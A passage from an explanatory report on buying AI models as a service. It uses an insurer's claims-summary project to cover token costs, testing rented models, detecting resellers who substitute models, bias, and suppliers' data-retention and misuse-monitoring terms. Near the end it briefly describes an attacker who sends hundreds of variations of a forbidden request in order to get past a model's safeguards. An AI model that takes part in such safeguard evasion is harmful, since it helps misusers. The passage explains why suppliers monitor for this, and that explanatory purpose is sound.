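| Reasoning model, standard prices | $160 | $80 | $500 | $740 |
| Reasoning model, caching and batch | $80 | $2 | $250 | $332 |

Caching saves $76 at standard prices, assuming the instructions are still in the cache for nearly every request. It doesn't reduce the cost of processing the files, which are new each time. Storing the instructions again for each night's run adds about ten cents a month. The batch discount then halves the remaining cost. If the insurer wants OpenAI to process the files in a particular region, it has to pay 10% more, raising the $132 to $145.

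The last two rows are for a reasoning model that is assumed to generate five times as many output tokens. Its price per token is the same, but the insurer pays more than twice as much at standard prices and two and a half times as much with the discounts.

Token counts also depend on the supplier. Costa reports that when a supplier changes how it splits text into tokens, the count for the same text can change by more than 10%. The insurer should therefore count its tokens separately for each supplier before it compares prices.

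### Why the bill is hard to foresee

A reasoning model works through a problem in text before it writes its answer. The customer may never see this text but pays for it as output. Google's price list, for example, gives an output price "including thinking tokens". Customers can usually choose how much reasoning the model does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels of effort, from low to max. On OpenAI's rate card for ChatGPT Enterprise, a token generally costs the same at every level, so a buyer cannot tell from the price how much more a higher level will cost. To find out, the buyer has to run some files at each level and count the tokens.

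Agents are harder still to predict, because they call the model repeatedly and usually send it everything that has happened so far. If an agent starts with *c* tokens, adds *d* tokens at each step and takes *n* steps, the model reads this many tokens in total:

total input tokens = *n* × *c* + *d* × *n* × (*n* − 1) ÷ 2

Suppose the insurer replaced its single request with an agent that also looked up the policy and earlier claims. With a 4,000-token file, 1,000 new tokens per step and ten steps, the model would process 85,000 input tokens, 21 times as many as before. With twenty steps, it would process 270,000. At $2 per million tokens, ten steps would cost 17 cents a file, or $3,400 a month, for input alone. Caching could reduce the 17 cents to about 4 cents because most of the input at each step repeats earlier input.

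Agents use roughly seven times as many tokens as single requests on average, according to Costa, but costs vary widely between tasks. On GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, a correct answer from OpenAI's o1 cost more than seven times as much for the hardest questions as for the easiest. A firm that budgets from a trial on easy cases could therefore badly underestimate its bill.

The length of an ordinary answer also varies, sometimes for odd reasons. In *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption*, Alavi, Nozari and Luangrath (2025) tested whether the politeness of a prompt affects the length of the answer. They took English prompts from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and had OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo rewrite each one in the opposite tone, so that "Find me a protein powder" might become "Can you please find me a protein powder?" They kept the 15,961 pairs whose versions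 differed by no more than five tokens, and sent both versions to GPT-4-Turbo through the API.

The less polite versions got longer answers, averaging 496 tokens against 483. After adjusting for prompt length, Alavi and colleagues put the difference at 14 tokens, or about 3%. They also asked 401 people to rate a small sample of answers and found no significant difference in quality.

The effect is probably real for that model, but it is small. Tone and prompt length together explained less than 1% of the variation in answer length. Most of the "non-polite" prompts were simply direct, so the experiment shows little about rudeness. GPT-4-Turbo is also an old model, and newer ones may behave differently. Alavi and colleagues estimate that plain prompts could earn OpenAI up to $11 million a month, but this assumes that the same 14-token difference applies to all of the roughly 2.2 billion requests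 a day. Including "please" in the insurer's instructions does no harm. Even 14 extra tokens per summary would cost it less than $3 a month, while choosing the wrong level of reasoning would cost a hundred times as much.

### What a correct answer costs

A cheap model that often fails can cost more than an expensive one that usually succeeds. The figure to compare is the cost per successful task:

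cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate + cost of catching failures

In Costa's example, an agent resolves support tickets. The token prices are from July 2026, and the token counts and success rates are invented but plausible. The weaker models use more tokens because they need more steps. The last column adds a human check, which Costa's example leaves out. An employee spends a minute on each attempt, at a cost of 50 cents, and sends failures back for another try.

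| Model | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success, without checks | Cost per success, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $0.24 | 75% | $0.32 | $0.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.13 | 45% | $0.29 | $1.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.04 | 12% | $0.37 | $4.53 |

Flash-Lite costs the least per attempt but the most per resolved ticket, because it needs more than eight attempts on average to resolve one and the employee has to check them all. These figures still understate the cost of the weak models, because they assume that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first. In practice, a model that gets a ticket wrong once will often get it wrong again, and somebody has to handle the ticket by hand.

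Price changes can quickly alter how the models rank on cost. By September, GPT-5.6 Luna cost a fifth of the July price used in Costa's example, according to OpenAI's *Pricing*. At that price, each success would cost about 6 cents without checks, by far the lowest of the three models. With checks, it would cost $1.17, still more than Sonnet, because the employee's time costs so much more than the tokens that the success rate matters more than the token price.

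The same is true of claims summaries. Claude Opus 5.5 would cost the insurer $520 a month for its files, and Claude Haiku 5.5 $13. Suppose each wrong summary costs a claims handler ten minutes, or about $6. Opus would then pay for itself if it made 85 fewer errors a month than Haiku, or fewer than one in every 200 files. The insurer can't find out from either price list whether it would. An unnoticed error, such as a wrong accident date that leads to a wrong payment, could easily cost more than a year of Opus.

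### Budget overruns and falling prices

Many companies spend more on AI than they planned. Costa cites a survey, published by DoiT with Sapio Research, of 500 finance leaders at American and British organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Of those organisations, 79% had overrun their AI budgets in the past year. In another survey, published by Mavvrik with Benchmarkit, 80% of 372 enterprises had missed their forecasts of AI infrastructure costs by more than 25%. DoiT and Mavvrik sell help with controlling cloud and AI costs, and presumably paid for the research, so both had an interest in finding a problem.

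DoiT, which itself works in cloud cost management, also found that organisations calling themselves advanced at managing cloud costs overran more often than beginners, and by more. Among the advanced organisations, 89% had overrun, by an average of 31%, compared with 69% of beginners, by an average of 16%. Costa suggests that the advanced organisations use more AI and that their methods, which suit costs that rise with the number of servers, work badly for token costs. The advanced organisations may also be better at noticing an overrun.

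Uber is a better-documented case. In May 2026, its technology chief said the company had used up its full-year AI budget by April, after giving coding agents to about 5,000 engineers. Heavy users cost $500 to $2,000 a month each. Uber then capped spending on these tools at $1,500 per employee per month.

Meanwhile, AI was getting much cheaper by one measure. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and looked for the cheapest model that reached each score at a given time. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of a 75% score on a test of PhD-level science, which cost about 30 cents a question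 in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites earlier work that found falls from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test and the level of performance. The fall itself is not in doubt, but a customer should not budget for a 13-fold one. As TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) points out, Epoch AI's report does not measure average prices. A customer gets the full saving only if it keeps switching to the cheapest model that can do the job, and each switch requires new tests.

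Most customers seem to spend the savings on better models and more work. The best models have become only a little cheaper per token. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, for example, lists a price 20% below Fable 5.1's. A firm that switches to the new model and replaces single requests with agents that use seven times the tokens would pay 5.6 times as much. *The Price of Progress* found the same pattern in research, where the cost of running benchmarks on leading models stayed flat or rose even as the price of reaching a given score fell.

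Payment data support the same conclusion. Costa reports that average monthly spending on tokens among Ramp's customers grew 13-fold in 18 months. At Epoch AI's rate, the price of a given capability would have fallen about 47-fold over a period that long. If customers had kept buying the same capability at the lowest price, their use would have had to grow about 600-fold to produce that much spending. It is much more likely that they moved to stronger models.

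The insurer could benefit from falling prices more than most, because summarising a claim will not get harder. If Haiku 5.5 or its successor passes the insurer's tests, the bill could stay below $50 for years. It would rise if the insurer also used the system to check coverage, draft letters and look for fraud.

### Keeping the bill under control

The first control is a spending cap, which takes minutes to set up and limits the damage from an unforeseen mistake, such as a program that sends the same file repeatedly. The insurer expects to pay $132 a month, so a $300 cap would leave room for a busy month. Someone has to be able to raise the cap quickly, because if the account reaches it on the 20th and stops, the month's remaining files get no summaries. An agent also needs a limit on its number of steps.

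Caps on the length of single answers are less precise. Alavi and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to answer a question in 100, 150, 200, 250 and 300 tokens, and got answers of 118, 152, 211, 237 and 306. The API can enforce a hard limit, but this can cut an answer off partway through. A limit of 800 tokens would stop an unusually long summary without affecting a typical one of 500. A reasoning model would need a higher limit because its hidden tokens usually count towards it too.

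Alerts give staff time to act before the account reaches its cap. The insurer normally spends about $6 per working day, so an alert at $15 would catch most problems. The supplier's own figures may arrive too late to trigger it. Costa found that Anthropic's usage reports take 4 to 24 hours to update and can change for up to 30 days. However, the API returns the number of tokens with every answer, so the insurer's software can keep a running total.

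Routing sends easy work to a small model and hard work to a large one. Costa cites RouteLLM, a routing system that reduced costs by 85% on one benchmark and 45% on another. In a variant called a cascade, the small model tries everything first and the large model handles only the failures. In Costa's ticket example, a cascade from GPT-5.6 Luna to Claude Sonnet 5 resolves 86% of tickets, compared with 75% for Sonnet alone, and costs slightly less per success, at 31 cents. A cascade works only if the software can detect failures, which is much easier with a rejected form than with a summary that leaves out an injury.

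If the insurer sent 80% of its files to Haiku 5.5 and the rest to Sonnet 5.5, its monthly bill would fall from $132 to about $32. Seventeen extra errors a month, at $6 each, would cancel the saving, and someone would have to build and maintain the routing. At Airbnb's volume, which is 375 times as large, the same split would save almost $38,000 a month, which could easily pay for that work.

The last control is attribution, which means recording which team or application caused each cost. The simplest method is to give every application its own API key. Firms that buy through a cloud platform may need to do more. Microsoft Foundry, for example, bills all of a customer's Claude use as a single line. A gateway, a program that passes on requests to several models, can record their costs in one place, but it misses anything that employees buy themselves. Costa describes a company that found $120,000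 a year of AI spending missing from every supplier's dashboard because staff had paid for all of it with company cards. The insurer has only one application and could do without attribution for now, but separate keys are free and easier to introduce before there is a second.

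## Testing a model that cannot be inspected

The insurer has to test the candidate models itself, because price lists don't show how many claims each would get wrong. It can only test them from the outside, by sending inputs and checking the outputs.

### Four problems with closed models

La Malfa and colleagues group the difficulties of closed models under four names: accessibility, replicability, reliability and trustworthiness.

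Accessibility is about who can use and study a model. Developers keep parameters and source code secret to protect their lead, and sell access under commercial licences. The price is usually the same everywhere, so some users in poorer countries cannot afford it. The insurer can, but it can judge the model only by its answers because the parameters and code are secret.

A test is replicable if repeating it gives the same result. This is hard to achieve with a rented model because suppliers replace old versions, sometimes with little notice, and most models pick their words partly by chance. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. At zero, a model should always choose the most probable token, but La Malfa and colleagues cite reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave varying answers even then. So if the insurer gets a different summary of the same file the next day, it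 can't conclude that the supplier changed the model.

Reliability is about whether a test score predicts performance on real work. The score may not do so if the questions were on the web and ended up in the model's training data. La Malfa and colleagues cite a paper that suggested GPT-4 could ace exams at MIT. Its authors withdrew it after other researchers raised several objections, including that the model might have seen the questions in training. A test that a customer sends can also end up in the training data if the supplier trains on its customers' requests. The insurer's old claims files have never been on the web, so they make a better test than any public exam, as long as the supplier does not train on them.

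In the paper, trustworthiness concerns the model's explanations. If a claims handler asks the model why it put the accident on 3 March, it will produce a plausible reason, but that reason is also generated text and may not describe how the model arrived at the date. The handler should check the date in the file instead.

La Malfa and colleagues want suppliers to keep old versions available for longer and to publish a log of every change to a model's parameters. Customers can't force suppliers to do either, but they can run the same test repeatedly and track the results. La Malfa and colleagues consider this the most practical remedy, though a costly one.

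### A test on the insurer's own files

The insurer could build such a test in a few weeks, with claims handlers doing most of the work.

1. Collect real cases. The insurer draws 200 files at random from the past year. It also picks a few dozen awkward ones, such as bad scans and files with two accidents, and scores them separately so that they don't distort the main result.

2. Write the marking rules before anyone sees a summary. For example, a summary is correct if it gives the accident date, every injury and every sum claimed, and adds nothing that is missing from the file. Two handlers then mark the same 30 summaries. Where they disagree, the rules are probably too vague.

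3. Run several models with the same instructions and mark the results blind. Someone removes the models' names and shuffles the summaries, and mixes in some that experienced handlers wrote. Without the human summaries, the insurer would not know whether 92% is a good score.

4. Count errors by severity. A missing injury could change a payment, while a misspelt street name will probably do no harm. A model with sixteen trivial errors may be a better choice than one with six serious ones.

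5. Set the pass mark in advance, or the temptation will be to set it just below the favourite's score. The insurer might require 90% correct and no more serious errors than its own handlers make.

6. Pin the version. Many suppliers let customers call a fixed, dated version of a model, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, instead of whatever is newest. The insurer should also record its instructions and the level of reasoning, because a change in either can alter the summaries as much as a new model would.

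7. Repeat the test after each change. The insurer will have to do this sooner or later even if it is happy with its model, because suppliers retire old versions.

Retesting is tedious, and many firms seem to put it off. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied requests to open-weight models through AI Ping, a Chinese service that measures hosts and routes requests between them. They found that customers kept using older versions after newer ones came out. They suggest this is because a version that has passed a firm's tests becomes a stable baseline, though their data can't confirm it.

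### How many files the test needs

Suppose a model gets 184 of the 200 files right, or 92%. Another 200 files would give a slightly different score. The usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Here *p* is the share of correct summaries and *n* is the number of files. When *p* is 0.92 and *n* is 200, the margin is 3.8 percentage points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be from 88% to 96%. This result is not enough to show that the model meets a 90% pass mark, but a score of 95% would be.

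Serious errors are harder to measure because they are rare. If the handlers find none in 200 files, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 300 serious errors a month. The table shows how both kinds of uncertainty shrink as handlers check more files. It assumes that a handler needs six minutes to mark each summary.

| Files marked | Margin around a score of 92% | Serious errors a month that the test could miss | Marking time |
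|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.5 points | Up to 1,160 | 5 hours |
| 200 | 3.8 points | Up to 300 | 20 hours |
| 500 | 2.4 points | Up to 120 | 50 hours |
| 880 | 1.8 points | Up to 70 | 88 hours |

Almost all of the cost is labour. Summarising 200 files at GPT-6.2 Sol's prices costs less than $4, while 20 hours of a handler's time costs about $720.

Picking the best of several models introduces a further error. If five models are each right 92% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, the top score on 200 files will be about 94% through luck alone. The insurer should test the winner again on fresh files before relying on its score.

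Comparing two versions takes more files than measuring one. Suppose an update lowers the true rate from 92% to 88%. That would add 800 wrong summaries a month, at a cost of $4,800 if each one wastes ten minutes of a handler's time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the insurer needs this many files for each version:

files per version = 7.85 × (*p*₁ × (1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂ × (1 − *p*₂)) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

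The 7.85 comes from the chosen 80% and 5%. With 0.92 and 0.88, the answer is about 880 files per version.

The insurer can usually manage with fewer if both versions summarise the same files. A file that is easy or hard for both versions then has no effect on the comparison, and only the files on which one version is right and the other wrong matter:

files = 7.85 × share of files on which only one version is right ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

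If only the old version is right on 6% of the files and only the new one on 2%, the share is 8% and the insurer needs about 390 files. If the two versions' errors are independent, the share rises to 18% and the saving disappears. Related versions probably make errors on many of the same files, so 390 is a reasonable figure to plan with. The handlers can also reuse their marks for the old version, which leaves only 390 new summaries to mark. Marking them takes 39 hours and costs about $1,400, much less than a month of the extra errors.

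### Changes without a new version number

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) provided the best-known early evidence that rented models change. It compared how the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 answered the same questions. The paper's first version reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and that the share of its programs that ran without changes fell from 52% to 10%.

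The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor soon pointed out that both measures were misleading. All the numbers in the test were prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither was checking whether the numbers were prime. Many of the June programs failed to run only because the model had put formatting marks around the code. When Chen and colleagues added non-prime numbers to the test, the fall in accuracy was smaller, from 84% to 51%. GPT-4's behaviour had changed, which can break a customer's software, but the paper did not show that the model had become less capable. The insurer could make the same mistake if it tested only files that contain an injury, because a model that reported an injury in every file would get full marks.

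Those were dated versions, so a customer could have pinned either one. Pinning does not help when the supplier runs the model incorrectly. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how this happened to Claude in August and September 2025.

On August 5, Anthropic began mistakenly sending some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load made it much worse, and 16% of requests went to the wrong servers in the worst hour on August 31. A second error, from August 25, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A third, caused by a fault in the software that prepares models for Google's chips, sometimes made the system discard the most probable next token. Anthropic says that it never lowers quality because of demand or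 server load.

At a rate of 0.8%, the first error would have affected 160 of the insurer's files in a month but only one or two in a test of 200, too few for a test of that size to reveal the error. Anthropic's own tests also missed the errors, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The risk also depended heavily on which platform customers used to reach the model. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's cloud, and neither platform had the other two errors.

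In 2026, the problem was in the software around the model. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained for weeks that it had got worse, and Fortune (2026) warned in April that the company could lose goodwill among developers and businesses. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. In March, Anthropic lowered the default level of reasoning from high to medium to make answers faster. Later that month, a bug began deleting the model's earlier reasoning during some sessions, which made it forgetful. In April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, and one of its tests later showed that this reduced performance by 3%. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three by April 20.

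Customers who called the same models through the API were unaffected. A customer using the API writes its own instructions and can set the level of reasoning, while a subscriber gets whatever the supplier has chosen. This is another reason for the insurer to prefer the API to 300 subscriptions.

Suppliers' public notices are of limited help. On October 27, 2026, OpenAI opened an incident called *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance*, which covered three parts of its API, including the batch service that the insurer would use overnight. The first notice mentioned only "a potential issue", so a customer could not tell whether answers were worse or just slow.

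The insurer can watch for sudden changes itself with little labour. Its claims system holds the accident date and policy number for most files, so a simple program can compare them with the summaries each night. With 950 files a night, a jump in wrong dates from 1% to 4% would stand out by the next morning. The program can also flag summaries that are unusually short or contain foreign characters. It won't detect a missing injury, so a handler should still mark ten random summaries a day, which takes an hour.

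### When a reseller serves a different model

Companies that sell access to a model sometimes answer some or all requests with a cheaper model, or with a compressed copy of the one the customer paid for, under the same name. This is called model substitution. Compression stores each parameter with fewer digits, so the model needs less memory and usually runs faster. The company can save a lot of money, and nobody can recognise a substitute from a single answer.

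The worst results come from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 without disclosing where they get it. Many of these services' users live in countries where the developers don't sell access. From September to December 2025, the researchers tested eight models at each of three popular resellers. They used fingerprinting, which compares a model's answers to carefully chosen questions with a database of known models' answers.

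Of the 24 combinations, 11 matched a different model from the one advertised. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, and one of them charged OpenAI's full price for it. In four of the 11 cases, however, the answers matched a larger or newer model from the same family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini.

Zhang and colleagues checked their method on six set-ups in which they knew the true model. Fingerprinting flagged a genuine model as a substitute 3% of the time and missed a substitute 5% of the time. At the 3% rate, chance would explain about one of the 11 mismatches. But the three resellers do not represent the whole market, and the study deliberately left out official channels such as Azure. It therefore gives the insurer a good reason to avoid unofficial resellers but provides no evidence against the large cloud platforms.

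A matching fingerprint also doesn't guarantee quality. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three resellers, yet it answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had switched off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. A test on real cases would have exposed the problem, whatever its cause.

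Even legitimate hosts of the same open-weight model each run it a little differently. Li and colleagues found that hosts of the same named model varied in speed, in the length of text they accepted and in how they reported errors, but did not check whether the parameters were the same. Gao, Liang and Guestrin had already checked this for Meta's Llama models in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They gave the same prompts to each host and to a model running Meta's original parameters, then tested statistically whether both sets of answers could have come from the same model. For 11 of 31 offerings, the answers differed from the original's. The test can't distinguish fraud from compression or an unusual setting, so this is evidence of inconsistent service but not necessarily of cheating.

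Compression is particularly hard to detect. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained programs to tell the answers of four models from those of their compressed versions, and the programs did no better than chance. Standard exams were little help either, as Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a broad exam and its compressed version scored 77.8%. Asking the model what it is also failed, because models can rarely report such details accurately and a host can instruct them to give a false name. Gao and colleagues' test worked on some larger models but failed when only a fifth of the answers came from the compressed version.

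Two papers from 2026 report better detection, though with limits. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* tested a very small model compressed to a quarter of its size. It estimates that, with a prompt that allows many different answers, about 72 requests would expose a host that used the compressed version a tenth of the time. With a more predictable prompt, the method barely worked.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a way to detect a host that answers some requests with a different model from the one advertised. The tester runs a copy of the advertised model and calculates how unlikely that model would be to write each of the host's answers. Honest hosts use different settings, which shift all the results in the same direction, so the method first corrects for that shift. It then counts the answers that are still very unlikely. In 13 of 16 trials, 200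 requests costing less than 16 cents in API fees gave the method at least a 69% chance of catching a host that substituted a tenth of its answers. In another trial, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, and the method never caught it when it wrote a tenth of the answers. Across 26 apparently honest services, the method raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. It treats some compression of the model as legitimate.

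API-TAIL needs the model's parameters, so a customer can't use it on GPT or Claude. The strongest software check that Cai and colleagues tried also needs them, because it compares the probabilities that the host's model and a trusted copy assign to each token. The host must also reveal its probabilities, and many hosts don't.

Cai and colleagues think the most robust solution is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that lets a customer verify which software and parameters it is running. In their trial, it slowed a busy server by less than 3%. However, the supplier has to offer it, and the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

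If the insurer buys from the developer or a large cloud platform, it faces little risk of outright fraud and can rely on its own test set, which measures whether the summaries are right. If it rents an open-weight model from a smaller host, it should ask for a written statement of the exact version and level of compression, and run the full test on that host's service even if the same model scored well elsewhere.

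### A general service in a particular setting

Brecker, Lins and colleagues (2023) interviewed 39 suppliers, customers and consultants for *Artificial Intelligence as a Service: Trade-Offs Impacting Service Design and Selection*. They concluded that no single service suits everyone, because a service's traits depend on one another and customers often have to give up some of one to get more of another.

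According to Anthropic's two accounts, less reasoning made Claude Code faster but worse at its job, and in 2025 privacy rules that kept engineers from reading customers' conversations also slowed their search for the bugs. An insurer that sends hospital letters would surely want those rules, so it has to accept slower repairs and do more of its own checking.

Fairness is another problem for services that suppliers build for everyone. *Out of Context* (Lewicki, Lee and colleagues, 2023) argues that whether a system is fair depends on where and on whom an organisation uses it. A supplier with thousands of customers can't foresee all those settings, and a customer who knows the setting can't see how the supplier built or tested the model. Bias can therefore go unnoticed even when both have acted carefully. The paper mainly analyses how such services work and predates most business use of language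 models.

Later research found the problem in a task very similar to the insurer's. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took the case notes of 617 people receiving social care in England, created versions with the person's sex swapped, and had several models summarise both. Google's Gemma described men's health needs more directly and played down women's, though the facts were the same. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. The result applies to those models, both now old, but it shows that a summary can be unfair without containing a false statement. An insurer's handler who reads that a woman "manages well despite her limitations" may offer her less than a man with the same injury.

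Language is a likely source of unequal treatment too. La Malfa and colleagues note that models perform worse in less common languages, and a regional insurer may well have customers who write in one. An average score can hide the difference. If 30 of the 200 test files are in a minority language, the margin of error for that group is about 10 points, so the insurer would need more of these files to learn anything useful.

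To test whether summaries differ by sex, the insurer can copy Rickman's method. It would take 100 injury files, leave out any in which the injury depends on the person's sex, swap the names and pronouns in the rest, and have the model summarise both versions. Handlers would then compare each pair of summaries without knowing which came from the original file, and note any difference in how serious the injury sounds. Some differences will be due to chance, so the insurer should also have the model summarise each original file twice and see how much those pairs differ.

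## Checking what happens to the data sent

The insurer's claims files include hospital letters, so the insurer needs to know what a supplier does with a file after returning the summary. Suppliers make up to six promises to business customers about training, retention, zero data retention, storage, processing and staff access. Each promise has exceptions, and one exception applies to the overnight batch jobs that would halve the insurer's bill.

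### What each promise covers

A promise not to train on customer data means the supplier won't use requests and answers to adjust its models. OpenAI has made this promise for its API since March 2023, unless a customer opts in to training. The promise protects claimants from a model that might later repeat their details to a stranger, but it does not stop the supplier from storing a file or letting an employee read it.

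Limited retention means the supplier deletes requests and answers after a fixed period, often 30 days. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can contain full prompts and answers, for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people. With 30-day retention, a supplier would hold about 20,000 of the insurer's files at any time, and an attacker who broke into its systems could steal them all.

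Zero data retention means that the supplier does not store a request or its answer after returning the answer. OpenAI and Anthropic grant it only on application, and neither extends it to features that need storage, such as batch jobs. Anthropic keeps batch data for 29 days and does not block excluded features for customers with zero data retention, according to its *API and data retention*. A programmer who chose batch processing for the discount could therefore lose zero data retention for every claims file without seeing an error.

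Suppliers also make exceptions for suspicious content. Anthropic may keep a flagged conversation for up to two years. If its filters wrongly flagged one claims file in a thousand, Anthropic could eventually hold 480 of these files. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse, and a person reviews them. The software could conceivably flag a photograph of an injured child in a claims file by mistake.

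Temporary copies are a smaller exception. Google's Gemini models cache customers' data for up to 24 hours by default, and some write part of it to disk. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* explains how to switch off caching. When customers let a model look things up in Google Search, Google stores their search queries for up to three days, and they can't switch this off.

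Regional storage means any copy the supplier keeps stays in the chosen region. Regional processing means the model also runs there. OpenAI offers storage in ten regions but processing in only three of them: the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. A British customer can therefore store its data in the UK while the model processes it elsewhere. Neither promise covers what OpenAI calls system data, such as billing records and usage statistics.

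Microsoft draws the same distinction with its deployment types. Stored data stays in the customer's chosen geography even with a "Global" deployment, but requests may be processed wherever Microsoft runs the model. A European data zone keeps processing within the zone. Microsoft classes batch processing as Global, so if the insurer uses the overnight discount, its hospital letters could be processed outside Europe.

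Restricted staff access means that only certain employees can read customers' data, and only for certain reasons. At Microsoft, software can examine everything, but human reviewers can see only content that the company's monitoring has flagged or that is part of a suspicious pattern. They need a manager's approval each time. For models deployed in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the reviewers are also located there.

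### How suppliers' terms differ

The table compares terms from late 2026. It draws on the suppliers' documentation, including abuse-monitoring pages from Google Cloud and AWS (*Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*). For personal accounts, it draws on OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025).

| Route | Training on customer data | What the supplier keeps by default | Zero data retention |
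|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Only if the customer opts in | All requests, up to 30 days | On approval, but not for batch jobs |
| Anthropic's API | Only with permission | All requests for 30 days on the standard setting | On approval, but not for batch jobs or, usually, the strongest models |
| Amazon Bedrock | No | Nothing for most models; flagged requests to OpenAI's closed models and all requests to Claude Fable, up to 30 days | A setting for most models, on approval for the rest |
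| Google Cloud | Only with permission | Flagged requests to Gemini, up to 90 days; all requests to Claude Fable and recent GPT models, up to 30 days | The customer switches off several features; some models need approval |
| Microsoft Foundry, models sold by Microsoft | Only with permission | Samples of suspicious requests | Human review and its storage off on approval; some features still store data |
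| Personal ChatGPT account | Depends on the user's settings | Chats until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Not available |

The rules for the same model can depend on which provider the customer rents it from. By default, OpenAI logs every request to a recent GPT model on its own API, and so does Google, while AWS keeps only the requests that its software flags. The rules can also depend on the customer's contract. Google exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from the 90-day logs, but a firm of 300 people that signed up online probably doesn't have such an agreement.

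Paid subscriptions also have different retention terms from the API. Anthropic excludes the ordinary chat windows of its Teams and Enterprise plans from zero data retention. Its description of the API is unclear too, because it states on the same page that it does not keep conversations by default and that 30-day retention is "standard". The insurer should get the retention terms for its own account in writing.

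### The case for monitoring customers

Suppliers keep some prompts because a feature needs them, such as letting a user continue a chat the next day. They keep most of the rest to look for misuse. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'*, by Javadi, Cloete and colleagues (2020), argued for this when AIaaS still mostly meant services such as image recognition and translation.

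Their argument starts from the fact that a customer can sign up in a few clicks without anyone at the supplier asking what the service is for. The same object-recognition service can count boxes in a warehouse or support video surveillance. The supplier profits from both uses and plays a more direct part in them than a company that only rents out servers. It also has selfish reasons to check how customers use the service, since it wants to avoid a scandal, enforce its terms and stop customers from copying its model.

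Javadi and colleagues propose watching for particular warning signs. For face recognition, these are a high rate of requests, many faces in one image, many different faces over time, and repeated searches for the same person. A service that often detects protest placards and faces in the same pictures may be helping someone monitor demonstrations. To catch unforeseen misuse, they suggest comparing each customer's behaviour with its own past behaviour and with that of other customers.

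These signs only suggest misuse. A stadium that counts its visitors would trigger several of them, and the paper did not test how often false alarms would occur. But comparing requests with past behaviour could work well for a customer like the insurer, which sends about 950 similar requests a night. If a thief used the insurer's API key to write malware by day, the change would be obvious from the times and sizes of the requests alone, which the supplier already records for billing.

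Most misuse of a language model is harder to detect without reading the text, so monitoring for it conflicts with confidentiality. Javadi and colleagues point out that a supplier that monitors personal data for its own purposes probably takes on full legal responsibility for that use under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. For health data, they think the supplier would probably also need people's explicit consent. But the supplier can't find out who those people are without reading the data first. The insurer's claimants, for example, have no account with the supplier and may never have heard of it.

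Javadi and colleagues also saw a legal reason for suppliers not to look for misuse. EU law protected passive hosts from liability for customers' illegal content as long as they did not know about it, so a supplier that looked might lose that protection. The Digital Services Act of 2022 has since reduced this risk, because a host no longer loses its protection merely by investigating in good faith. The problem of consent for health data remains, though Javadi and colleagues note that a law requiring suppliers to monitor could solve it.

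### Retention rules for the strongest models

Until 2026, suppliers mostly handled the conflict by having software check each request as it arrived and storing little or nothing for customers with zero data retention. Anthropic changed this on June 9, 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It now requires 30 days' data retention for all versions of both. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models subject to this rule, the latest from November. The rule applies on every cloud platform that offers them.

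Anthropic's reason for retaining data is that some attacks show up only across many requests. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. If a system keeps no record of the others, each looks like an isolated failure. This is a good argument for keeping some record, but it doesn't establish who should hold that record.

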